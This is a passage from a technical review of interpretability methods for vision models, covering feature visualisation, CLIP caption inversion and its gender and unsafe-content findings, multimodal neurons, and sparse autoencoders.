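Ghiasi and colleagues also used a low-pass filter to remove fine detail from the ImageNet test images. The filter keeps gradual changes in brightness and colour and removes rapid ones. The ResNets' accuracy fell steeply, while the transformers' accuracy fell much less. Ghiasi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that transformers depend less on texture, which fits a 2018 finding that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape.

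The same differences in training data apply here, and a low-pass filter blurs the edges that define shapes as well as removing texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured this on 800 photographs. By their measure, Gaussian blur, a common low-pass filter, preserved 66% of the shape information, while a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges, preserved 80%.

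A ResNet-50 trained by a basic recipe kept 80% of its original accuracy on photographs passed through the bilateral filter. It kept only 28% when Burgert and colleagues cut the photographs into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape but leaves texture intact. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so the percentages may not hold for harder images.

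A second ResNet-50, with the same architecture but trained by a modern recipe, kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled photographs. Training alone therefore more than doubled the network's tolerance of shuffling, and it could also account for some or all of the transformers' resilience to blur. That resilience means that the transformer can often classify an image without fine detail. It still keeps much of that detail, since inverse networks can recover it from the last block.

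### Matching real photographs instead of maximising a unit

Later methods try to make the pictures more natural. MACO (2023) uses the Fourier transform to describe an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and changes only the positions of the crests. Its pictures still often contain many copies of the same motif, because each extra copy can raise the unit's value.

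*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) synthesises an image whose features match the distribution of those in real photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a class, the reference images are 50 random photographs of it. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that excite it most.

The comparison uses sorted lists. For each channel in a few selected layers, the method sorts the values at all positions in each reference and averages the sorted lists. It then pairs the highest value in the synthesised image with the highest reference value, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. If z<sub>i</sub> is the value at position i, r the averaged list and rank(i) the place of z<sub>i</sub> in the sorted order, the loss for the channel is

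$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i-r_{\mathrm{rank}(i)}\right)^2$$

Suppose a channel has the values 9, 8, 10 and 7 at four positions, and the sorted reference list is 0, 0, 1 and 6. The targets are then 1, 0, 6 and 0, in the same order as the positions. The search keeps one strong response and suppresses the other three, which discourages repeated motifs unless the photographs also contain them.

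For inner units, the method also weights each value by its estimated relevance to the unit. For example, an ear detector in an animal classifier might often be active in photographs with grass, and without this weighting the grass would also appear in the picture.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on class outputs of a ViT-L/32. The FID in the table compares each set of pictures with real photographs, using features from a ResNet-50.

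| Pictures | ViT-L/32 names the class | CLIP names the class | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | not given | 65.8% | not given |
| VITAL | 89.6% | 56.0% | 174 |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100% | 38.5% | 270 |
| MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% | 281 |
| Simpler Fourier method | 17.0% | 10.3% | 332 |

CLIP recognised the VITAL pictures nearly as often as real photographs. Plug-In Inversion did better than VITAL only when tested on the network that produced the pictures, whose class score it optimises directly. VITAL's low FID is less surprising, since the method is designed to match feature statistics.

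Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well a picture fitted a given word, and how well pictures for inner units fitted the image patches that excite those units. VITAL's pictures received far more high ratings than those from the other methods in both tasks. The participants then described pictures without a hint, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods.

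A second study, with 42 people, came closer to testing understanding. Participants saw pictures made from a ResNet-50 and predicted how changes such as covering part of an image would affect a unit. For inner units, they were right in 95.2% of cases with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the simpler Fourier method. VITAL's lead was much smaller than in the ratings, so a picture can look far clearer without improving predictions nearly as much. The study covered only nine inner units. The paper's results for transformers concern class outputs, so they don't show whether VITAL would clarify the inner feed-forward units that Ghiasi and colleagues pictured.

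On the ResNet-50, the older methods also failed to match the response to real photographs. Görgün and colleagues tested 90 inner units and found that pictures from MACO and the Fourier method excited them less on average than the 50 photographs that excite each unit most. Both methods try to maximise the response, so their constraints or the search itself must have kept them from reaching the maximum. Other searches have produced much stronger responses than natural images do. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts brain activity from the features of a 40-layer ViT. Their images raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area to about four times its level for a photograph of a face.

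VITAL's pictures depend heavily on the reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the references for a ResNet-50, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The references act as an image prior, much like the training photographs of an inverse network. If all the references for a stop-sign unit show red signs, the picture will probably be red, even if a green sign would excite the unit just as much.

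### Leaving out the background patches

Synthesising images from large transformers is slow because every step passes the whole image forward and backward through the network. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) reduced this computation in *Sparse Model Inversion* by dropping patches during the search. They synthesise images for a chosen class and measure how strongly the CLS token attends to each patch in the last layer. At steps 50, 100, 200 and 300 out of 4,000, they remove the 30% of the remaining patches that receive the least attention. Fewer than 50 of the 196 patches are left after the fourth removal.

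On DeiT-Base, a label-trained transformer of the same size as ViT-B/16, this made the search 3.79 times faster and cut memory use by 63%. The images are meant to replace training data that is no longer available, for instance when compressing a network by storing its weights with fewer bits. DeiT-Base normally reaches 81.85% accuracy on ImageNet. After compression to 4-bit weights, it reached 77.51% when the sparse images, which leave out the backgrounds, guided the process and 75.99% when complete images did.

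In a separate measurement, the patches identified as background lowered the classification loss only from 10.78 to 10.69 during the search, while the foreground patches lowered it to 0.12. This is compatible with the finding that transformers recognise many photographs from the background alone, because Hu and colleagues define background patches by how little attention they receive, so we would expect them to contribute little. At a loss of 0.12, the network also already gives the chosen class a probability of about 0.89, so drawing a suitable background could lower the loss only slightly further, even if the network would recognise that background in a photograph.

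Some backgrounds do appear in the complete images. A search for a sunflower also produced a gardener, and a search for a bird produced mountains and a lake. Hu and colleagues call these hallucinations and remove them, because a second network trained on the images could learn the same accidental associations. For someone studying the first network, the gardener is useful evidence that it associates people with sunflowers, and dropping the background patches would hide it.

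## Images optimised to match a caption in CLIP

CLIP's text encoder can turn any caption into a target for image optimisation, including captions for scenes nobody has photographed, whereas ImageNet classes provide only 1,000 targets. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) optimised images to study what CLIP associates with professions, social status and famous names. Earlier projects had often used CLIP to steer a separate image generator, whose training photographs could influence the results. Kazemi and colleagues avoided this influence by changing the pixels directly.

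### How the search works

Let V(x) be CLIP's vector for an image x, T(p) its vector for a caption p, and A<sub>k</sub> the random change made to the k-th of b copies of the image. The search looks for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\cos\big(V(A_k(x)),\,T(p)\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)\;-\;\beta\lVert x\rVert_1$$

TV is the total variation. The last term is the L1 penalty, which sums the absolute pixel values to keep them small. The paper's formula mistakenly adds the two penalties, as does the formula in the 2022 paper by Ghiasi and colleagues.

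The search starts from random noise in an image 64 pixels wide. It enlarges the image to 128 pixels at step 900 and to 224 at step 1,800, and stops after 3,400 steps. At each step it rotates copies of the image by up to 30 degrees, shifts and rescales them, varies their colours slightly, and half the time also adds noise. These changes act as an image prior, as they do in the search for images that excite a unit. Most of the published pictures come from the ViT-B/16 version of OpenAI's CLIP.

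Unlike feature inversion, caption inversion has no original photograph to compare the result with, and perhaps no image has a vector that exactly matches the caption's. D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* that CLIP's text and image vectors occupy slightly different regions, a separation known as the modality gap.

Caption inversion is closer to maximising a class score, with T(p) in place of a classification head's learned weights for a class. However, the cross-entropy used in Plug-In Inversion also falls when the image resembles the other 999 classes less, whereas the cosine similarity involves only one caption. A picture can therefore match "a nurse" well even if it matches "a doctor" equally well, and there is no direct penalty for adding things the caption doesn't mention.

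### A close match can be a poor picture

A small change to an image can change its CLIP vector a lot. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, altered AI-generated paintings to move their vectors along the direction in which the vectors of a mixed collection of human and AI paintings vary most. In four examples, no pixel value changed by more than 5% of its range, and the changes were almost invisible, but the vectors, which all have length 1, moved by 0.21 to 0.47.

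A search without a suitable prior exploits this sensitivity. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, found that optimising pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. To get recognisable pictures, they built the image from components P<sub>r</sub> of every size from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, enlarged them all to full size and added them up:

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

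They have no complete theory of why this works, but a possible reason lies in the gradients. If enlarging a component copies each of its values into a block of 32 × 32 pixels, the gradient for each value is the sum of the gradients for those 1,024 pixels. The contributions add up if the pixels should all become redder, but cancel if they should form a checkerboard. The search therefore changes broad areas of colour much faster than fine patterns.

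D'Orazio and colleagues used a small network that gives the colour at each position in an image, and adjusted its weights so that broad shapes settled before details. Their full method also starts from a stored picture with a similar caption, rotates the caption's vector towards the image vectors, and rewards similarity to real photographs. The plain version does none of these. The table covers methods that leave CLIP's weights unchanged, tested on COCO captions. For comparison, the trained image generator GLIDE has an FID of 12.2.

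| Method | Similarity to the caption (× 100) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | 61.4 | 140.1 |
| Fort and Whitaker, one CLIP model | 22.7 | 161.8 |
| Fort and Whitaker, three CLIP models | 36.9 | 121.6 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, plain version | 46.9 | 92.7 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, full method | 38.6 | 72.5 |

The pictures by Kazemi and colleagues match their captions best by far, but have the second-worst FID. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the target vector. Their own techniques made the pictures more realistic but also made them match their captions less closely. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) describes a related problem, in which even a search over CLIP vectors instead of pixels can end at a vector unlike those of realistic images.

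Very different pictures can also match a caption about equally well. When D'Orazio and colleagues repeated their search for one caption, the similarity stayed close to 0.315 (standard deviation 0.006), but the pixel values varied between runs with a standard deviation of about a fifth of the brightness range. Each picture is therefore one of many that score highly, and it needn't resemble the photographs that usually accompany such a caption.

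Having a separate model identify the images is a better test than the similarity score. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), Wybitul, Rando and colleagues applied Fort and Whitaker's method to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They synthesised images to match its internal vectors for over 100 words and phrases, then asked GPT-5 what the images showed. Given the category as a hint, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals synthesised from the first layer, but almost none of the famous people from any layer. Wybitul and colleagues treat such failures as inconclusive, because the search may have missed a suitable image.

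Many of their pictures contained the written word instead of the thing it names. For the caption "a stop sign", the letters STOP might raise the match as much as a red octagon would. Fort and Whitaker had the same problem with CLIP and reduced it by steering the search away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". GPT-5 can also read, so its recognition of a picture doesn't prove that the picture shows the object.

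### Blended concepts and reversed roles

Kazemi and colleagues obtained pictures of unlikely combinations, such as a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals, and compare this with image generators' ability to blend concepts. The pictures may have a simpler explanation. If the caption's vector is roughly a sum of directions for "panda", "scientist" and "chemicals", adding any of these things to the image raises its similarity to the caption, whether or not CLIP represents how they relate.

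This would also explain why the caption "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that CLIP treats a caption more like a set of words than a sentence. One picture is weak evidence for this, since a search that ignored word order would still get the roles right about half the time.

Larger tests support the conclusion for matching images with captions. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on images of two objects. For each image, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". On three sets of synthetic images, it chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

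The information was still present in both encoders. On the same three sets, linear probes trained on the image vectors identified the attribute of a given object in 95% to 99% of cases, and probes trained on the text vectors did so in at least 99%. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a matrix M to adjust the text vectors before the comparison, replacing the dot product x · y with x · My. This raised CLIP's accuracy at choosing the right caption from 58% to 95% on the test images of one set, without changing the encoders. On real photographs with captions about relations between things, which are closer to the example of the dog and the kitten, such a matrix raised accuracy from 63% to 82%.

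The reversed picture therefore reflects a weakness in how CLIP compares images with captions. The image encoder may still represent which animal is big, but caption inversion maximises a comparison that doesn't use this information.

### Gender where the caption doesn't mention it

For each of ten captions about people, Kazemi and colleagues generated 100 pictures, each starting from different noise. Another CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, then classified each picture as showing a man or a woman.

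| Person in the caption | Classified as a woman, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Successful university student | 2 |
| Person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| Person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| Thief, dangerous person or criminal | 4 |
| Firefighter | 1 |
| Construction worker | 1 |
| Car mechanic | 3 |
| Paediatric nurse | 100 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 100 |
| Midwife | 100 |

The results are almost the same for high-paying and low-paying jobs, so they don't show a link between men and high status in particular. The pictures seem to show men by default, except for the three professions associated with women. When the caption specified a gender, the classifier assigned that gender to at least 98 of the 100 pictures.

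The classifier may share the associations under study. It could only assign one of two labels, so it might have classified an unclear figure in a hospital ward as a woman because of the ward. Its success on pictures optimised for captions that specify a gender doesn't rule this out, because those pictures may contain clearer cues.

Other tests of CLIP as a gender classifier give mixed results. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) reports close agreement with human labels on generated images. In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023), CLIP classified 140 people in generated pictures of doctors. It recognised 12 of the 13 women but labelled about one in six men as women. Mislabelling men as women can't explain why 98 students were labelled as men. But both studies used pictures from trained generators,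 and CLIP may make different mistakes on the less realistic pictures from caption inversion.

Even a perfect classifier wouldn't show how strong the association is, because the search exaggerates small preferences. Let g describe the person in the picture, from −1 for clearly a woman to 1 for clearly a man, and suppose that the similarity to the caption is

$$s = s_0 + \delta g$$

If δ is positive, however small, raising g raises the similarity, so a successful search always ends with a man. The differences can be small. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) found that pictures of male medical professionals scored on average 0.02 higher than those of female ones for "doctor", and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A count of 98 out of 100 therefore mainly shows the direction of CLIP's bias. It doesn't mean that CLIP gives a 98% probability that a successful student is a man, or that 98% of the students in its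 training photographs were men.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured the strength of such associations without optimising images. For each word, they took CLIP's average similarity to photographs of women, subtracted its average for photographs of men, and divided by the standard deviation. They also counted how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women or men in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. Across 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, a linear fit to these counts explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on which photographs of women and men they used.

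These results confirm that CLIP models have gender associations that largely follow the training data, but the near-unanimous counts aren't good evidence of how strong those associations are. In LAION-400M, about 42% of the detected people are men and 35% are women, with the rest mostly unclear, a much milder imbalance than 98 to 2. The comparison is indirect because OpenAI hasn't published the data it used to train CLIP.

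Kazemi and colleagues also caution that what they found by generating images with CLIP may not appear in its normal uses. When CLIP classifies a photograph, a difference of 0.02 in a caption's score changes the answer only if two captions' scores are that close. When an image is optimised to match a caption, the same difference can keep changing the image over thousands of steps.

### Sexual content from harmless captions

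Some harmless captions, including "A beautiful landscape" and "The map of the African continent", produced pictures that the automatic checker from the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. To measure how often this happened, Kazemi and colleagues synthesised 100 pictures for each of nine celebrities' names, using three ViT-B/16 models trained on different data. They report that the flags were especially common for female celebrities.

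| Training data | Flagged, out of 900 | Lowest and highest count per name, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 387 | 7 and 94 |
| LAION-400M | 228 | 3 and 53 |
| LAION-2B | 128 | 1 and 43 |

Because the architecture is the same, the differences must come from the data or another part of training. Kazemi and colleagues infer that OpenAI's training data probably contains a considerable amount of sexual material. The counts alone are uncertain evidence for this, because the checker uses a CLIP image encoder from OpenAI. The checker might respond to patterns that affect OpenAI's models in particular, even where a person would see nothing sexual.

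Kazemi and colleagues also looked for the words closest to the text vector of the name with 94 flagged pictures, and found many sexual terms. Several of these terms were also among the 200 words closest to an ordinary photograph of the person. CLIP therefore makes this association even when no picture is optimised.

The landscape is harder to explain. The words closest to the caption's vector were harmless, such as "scenic" and "nature", while those closest to the synthesised picture's vector were mostly vulgar insults. The list of 11,913 words included about 1,900 from collections of obscenities, insults and body parts. Insults have little to do with landscapes or nudity, so the picture's vector may lie far from the vectors of ordinary images.

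D'Orazio and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP modified to remove unsafe concepts, blocked harmful content. This suggests that the harmful content depends on what CLIP has learned and isn't just a by-product of optimising the images.

### Does more training data give better pictures?

Kazemi and colleagues show pictures from three CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 architecture, trained on 12 million, 15 million and 400 million image-caption pairs. The pictures from the model with the most training data look best, which suggests that the success of an inversion depends closely on the amount of training data.

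The evidence is a set of examples without scores, and the three collections also differ in their sources and captions. Kazemi and colleagues add that CLIP gives better pictures than ImageNet classifiers, but these models differ in their training task as well as the amount of data. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing pictures, for no obvious reason.

Picture quality can also improve greatly without training a new model on a larger collection. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) fine-tuned CLIP to resist small adversarial changes to its input. Images made with the tuned model reached an FID of 42.3 in the comparison by D'Orazio and colleagues, far better than any method in the table above. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports that the pictures were still often unrealistic and depended heavily on random changes during the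 search. A poor picture may therefore mean that an encoder is sensitive to tiny changes in the pixels, not that it has learned little about what the caption describes.

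## Whether CLIP has units for concepts rather than appearances

Caption inversion works with the vector at the end of CLIP's image encoder, but Ghiasi and colleagues reported units for music and death inside the encoder. They concluded that training on captions produces such units, whereas units in label-trained vision transformers respond to single objects or common backgrounds.

A unit responds to a concept if it fires for images that share a meaning but look different. A unit for music should respond to a violin, a singer and a page of sheet music. It shouldn't respond to a black dinner plate, even though the plate looks like a record.

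The claim that a unit represents a concept would be weaker if its top images shared a colour, texture or setting that could excite the unit by itself, such as a dark stage with coloured lights. It would also be weaker if only the highest-ranked images fitted the concept. Researchers often look at about ten images per unit, but the top 1% of ImageNet's training images contains 13,000. A unit whose ten strongest images all show musical equipment might respond mainly to shiny round things in the rest of that 1%.

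### Photographs, drawings and written names

The most thorough evidence comes from convolutional versions of CLIP, not from vision transformers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, concentrating on the mid-sized RN50-x4. One of its units responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to pictures of the word "spider". They call such units multimodal. For comparison, they show a unit in Inception v1, an older label-trained network, that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text.

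Written words are a demanding test, because the printed word "lemon" has neither the colour nor the shape of a lemon. A unit for yellow responds to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" as well as to the colour, which spelling can't easily explain. Spelling may explain other cases, such as a unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, so a unit that responds to written words may not be responding to their meaning.

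Goh and colleagues also looked beyond the images that excite a unit most. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images that excited it to different degrees. Among the images that raised its activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. They then collected photographs of various people speaking at a microphone. The unit responded most to Trump and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence, a difference that the shared setting can't explain.

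Another unit responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, above all the word "Ghana". When the researchers labelled more than 400 images, they found that its medium-strength responses, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. Someone who saw only the top images would have described the unit quite differently.

In a random sample of 50 units, the researchers could interpret 38. Another nine responded to several unrelated things, and three remained unexplained. But units for colours, drawing styles and watermarks also count as interpretable, so 38 isn't the number of concept units. A more relevant estimate is that about 4% of the units, or roughly 100 of the layer's 2,560, respond to a region of the world. Such a unit can respond to the names of the region's cities, its architecture and wildlife, and its place on an unlabelled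 map.

Goh and colleagues nevertheless avoid the term "concept neurons" because they think it encourages overinterpretation. The units also respond to associated things, as when a unit for Barack Obama fires for Michelle Obama, so the researchers compare the units to topics in a collection of texts. They also acknowledge that earlier models may have multimodal units that nobody has found. Such units may not require training on images and captions together. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that a transformer pretrained only on text has units that respond to the meaning of images.

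### Death and music in a vision transformer

The examples from CLIP's vision transformers rest on less evidence. Ghiasi and colleagues interpret one unit in layer 10 as a unit for morbidity. Its synthesised image resembles skulls and tombstones, and the ImageNet photographs that activate it most include ones of bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. The researchers interpret another unit in the same layer as a unit for music. Its synthesised image shows a disco ball, and its photographs show boomboxes, speakers, a record player, recording equipment and a performer.

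Three other units seem to respond to how a picture is composed. One, in layer 5, responds to separate images placed side by side, and Ghiasi and colleagues connect this with caption phrases such as "before and after". Another responds to views from above. For the third, the synthesised image shows a crowd, but the photographs show many copies of other objects, so the unit seems to respond more to repetition than to people.

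These three are weak examples of concepts as defined above. Images placed side by side have a long straight edge between them, and many copies of an object form a repeating pattern. A unit could respond to the edge or the pattern without being connected to the words in a caption.

Morbidity and music fit the definition better, but appearance could still contribute. Disco balls, records and loudspeakers are round, and many are dark or shiny. Skulls and skeletons are made of pale bone. A performer looks less like the other music images, and a bloody weapon looks less like bone, which favours the conceptual reading. However, the paper shows only seven of the ten highest-ranked photographs for each unit, and doesn't test images that look similar but have a different meaning.

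Using ImageNet also limits the evidence. It consists mainly of photographs of objects, so it offers little chance to test whether the music unit also responds to a drawing of a guitar or to the word "music". Tests of this kind were the most informative part of the work on convolutional CLIP.

The names are the researchers' interpretation. "Halloween" or "horror films" would fit the same photographs as "morbidity" but would predict different responses to other images. For example, a Halloween unit should respond to a carved pumpkin, and a morbidity unit to a funeral wreath. A name is untested until someone tries such images.

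The evidence is least complete for the comparison with label-trained networks. Ghiasi and colleagues say they didn't see units for concepts in vision transformers trained only as classifiers, but they give no count for either kind of network. A few striking examples could come from a very small fraction of the 36,864 feed-forward units in a ViT-B/16.

Nor is it easy to establish that a network lacks such units. Suppose that a fraction p of its units respond to concepts, and a researcher examines n random units without finding one. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

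$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 units without a single example, up to 1% of the network's units, or about 370, could still respond to concepts.

### Can people predict what excites a unit?

If CLIP's units stood for clear concepts, people might find their responses easier to predict. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this for nine networks. Two were CLIP models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, which the paper describes as trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from LAION. The other seven included a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet. The study did not include RN50-x4, the source of most of the multimodal examples.

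The researchers chose 84 random units from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. Each participant saw nine images that strongly excite the unit and nine that excite it least, then picked which of two further images excites it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants didn't have to name what the unit responds to, which avoids the problem of caption-like names.

With natural photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Neither CLIP's training nor a larger network or dataset gave a practically relevant advantage, and the newer designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet (Inception v1). Synthesised images helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried them. The researchers did not try them with the vision transformers because they considered the heavy noise in Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure hard to justify,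 and the images were unintelligible without it.

These averages don't rule out concept units in CLIP. Someone can pick the right image by its colour, so a unit for green could score as well as one for music. The samples are also small. If 1% of a network's units responded to concepts, a random sample of 84 would contain none of them 43% of the time.

In both CLIP models, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than earlier ones, while the same architectures trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend. The averages hide this difference. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large training sets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. This would fit the reports of concept units, since the morbidity and music units are in layer 10 of 12 and the multimodal units are in the last convolutional layer.

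In a harder version of the task, the researchers kept the same reference images for the two ResNet-50s but chose the two test images from less extreme parts of each unit's range. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and it fell almost to chance when the reference images were synthesised. The images that excite a unit most are evidently a poor guide to its weaker responses, as the "Ghana" unit also suggests.

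### Separating mixed meanings with sparse autoencoders

Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the kind of crowding that Ghiasi and colleagues suspected in attention units. In superposition, a combination of units represents each concept, and each unit helps represent several concepts. If this is common, studying single units is the wrong way to find concepts.

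A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites a layer's vector v as a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs v from the list. Papers usually call these numbers features, but "latents" avoids confusion with the features of a whole layer. In its basic form, the autoencoder learns the matrices W and D and the vectors b and c from

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wv+c),\qquad \hat v=Dz+b,\qquad L=\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

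The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is one latent's direction in the layer's vector space. The first term of the loss L penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises large or numerous latents. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the largest latents, such as the top 20.

Suppose a layer has two units but represents three things. A dog adds (1, 0) to the vector, a guitar adds (0, 1), and snow adds (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both dogs and snow. An autoencoder with three latents can give each thing its own direction. If it receives the vector (0.7, 0.7), it could use the snow latent at strength 1, or the dog and guitar latents at 0.7 each. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty is λ in the first case and 1.4λ in the second, so training favours the snow latent.

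That answer is right if snow is common and dogs rarely appear with guitars, but it could be wrong for a photograph of a dog next to a guitar. The autoencoder therefore adds its own assumption that few things are present at once, much as an inversion method adds an image prior.

### Latents in CLIP

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 24,576 latents on the patch tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP latent responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon crashes.

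These examples fit the definition of a concept better than the music unit does, because they include different styles and controls with a similar subject. The crash latent also responds to damaged metal in general, so crumpled surfaces may explain some of its responses, though probably not those to cartoons.

Stevens and colleagues then looked for matching latents in DINOv2. The closest match for Brazil responded to the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. The closest match for crashes didn't respond reliably to all the examples. They conclude that CLIP learns cultural and style-independent concepts that DINOv2 lacks.

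The search was one-sided because it started from striking latents in CLIP. DINOv2 might represent Brazil with several latents together, or have latents with no counterpart in CLIP. The examples also come from manual inspection. Since DINOv2 learns from neither labels nor captions, the comparison doesn't show which latents a label-trained transformer would have.

A latent can also respond to just one thing without responding to a concept. Blond hair, for example, is a single attribute, but it is defined by its colour. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows units of CLIP's ViT-B/32 that respond to mixtures of things, alongside latents that pick out blond hair, land or water backgrounds, and images containing text.

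### Measuring whether a latent has one meaning

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a score for how similar the images that excite a unit are. Let a<sub>n</sub> be the unit's response to image n, rescaled so that its lowest response is 0 and its highest is 1. Let s<sub>nm</sub> be the cosine similarity between DINOv2's vectors for images n and m. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by the responses:

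$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, a score of 1.00 would require nearly identical images throughout the dataset, so the researchers evidently used the weighted average they describe in words.

They applied the score to five depths of CLIP's ViT-L/14. The best original unit scored 0.01 at every depth, while the best latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the depth and the autoencoder. When the autoencoder had as many latents as the layer had units, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the original units. In a separate test, 71 people compared the top images of two units or latents and chose the more focused set. The majority answer matched the score in 79% of comparisons.

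Part of this large gap comes from how the score is calculated for units that are rarely zero. If a unit's responses spread evenly around zero, an ordinary image gets a rescaled response of about 0.5. Even if the unit's 100 strongest images out of 50,000 all show parrots, pairs of those images make up less than 0.01% of the total weight, so the unit scores barely higher than one whose strongest images are a random mixture. A latent, by contrast, is exactly zero for most images, so its score depends only on the images that activate it.

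The score is also higher when a latent's images look alike. The highest-scoring examples include a latent for close-up photographs of koalas. A photograph of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider" would probably have very different DINOv2 vectors, so a multimodal unit that responds to their shared meaning could score poorly.

A stronger test is to change a latent and see what happens. Pach and colleagues did this with LLaVA, a language model that receives its image input from CLIP. They gave it a plain white image, raised one latent at a time and asked for a one-word description. Across 1,000 latents, the average CLIP similarity between the answer and the images that activate the latent rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, photographs average 0.185 with random class names and 0.283 with correct ones. Raising many of these latents therefore shifts LLaVA's description toward what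 their top images show.

### Comparisons with label-trained transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closest to providing the missing count. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a label-trained ViT-B/16, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and a base-size DINOv2. They examined 200 latents per layer in each network, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them by hand into categories such as colour, texture, object and "semantic". The last category covers consistent high-level concepts, including those no single word describes.

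The proportions of the categories followed similar patterns in all three networks. The label-trained network also had latents that responded to the same feature despite some differences in appearance, such as one in layer 5 for the foreheads of various animals. In blind ratings, the researchers and 16 non-experts found latents easier to interpret than the original units at every layer.

This is evidence against a large difference in how many abstract latents the networks have, but the categories don't show whether CLIP has more concepts in the strict sense. The "semantic" category doesn't require images to look different, and animal foreheads still look fairly alike. All the autoencoders were also trained on ImageNet, which may contain too few drawings and written names for multimodal latents to form.

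The models also differ in how many latents are active at once. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports averages of about five per image for CLIP, eight for I-JEPA and nine for DINOv2. I-JEPA, like DINOv2, learns without labels or captions. CLIP's average might be lower because each latent covers a broader concept or because CLIP encodes fewer things in an image, and the counts fit both explanations.

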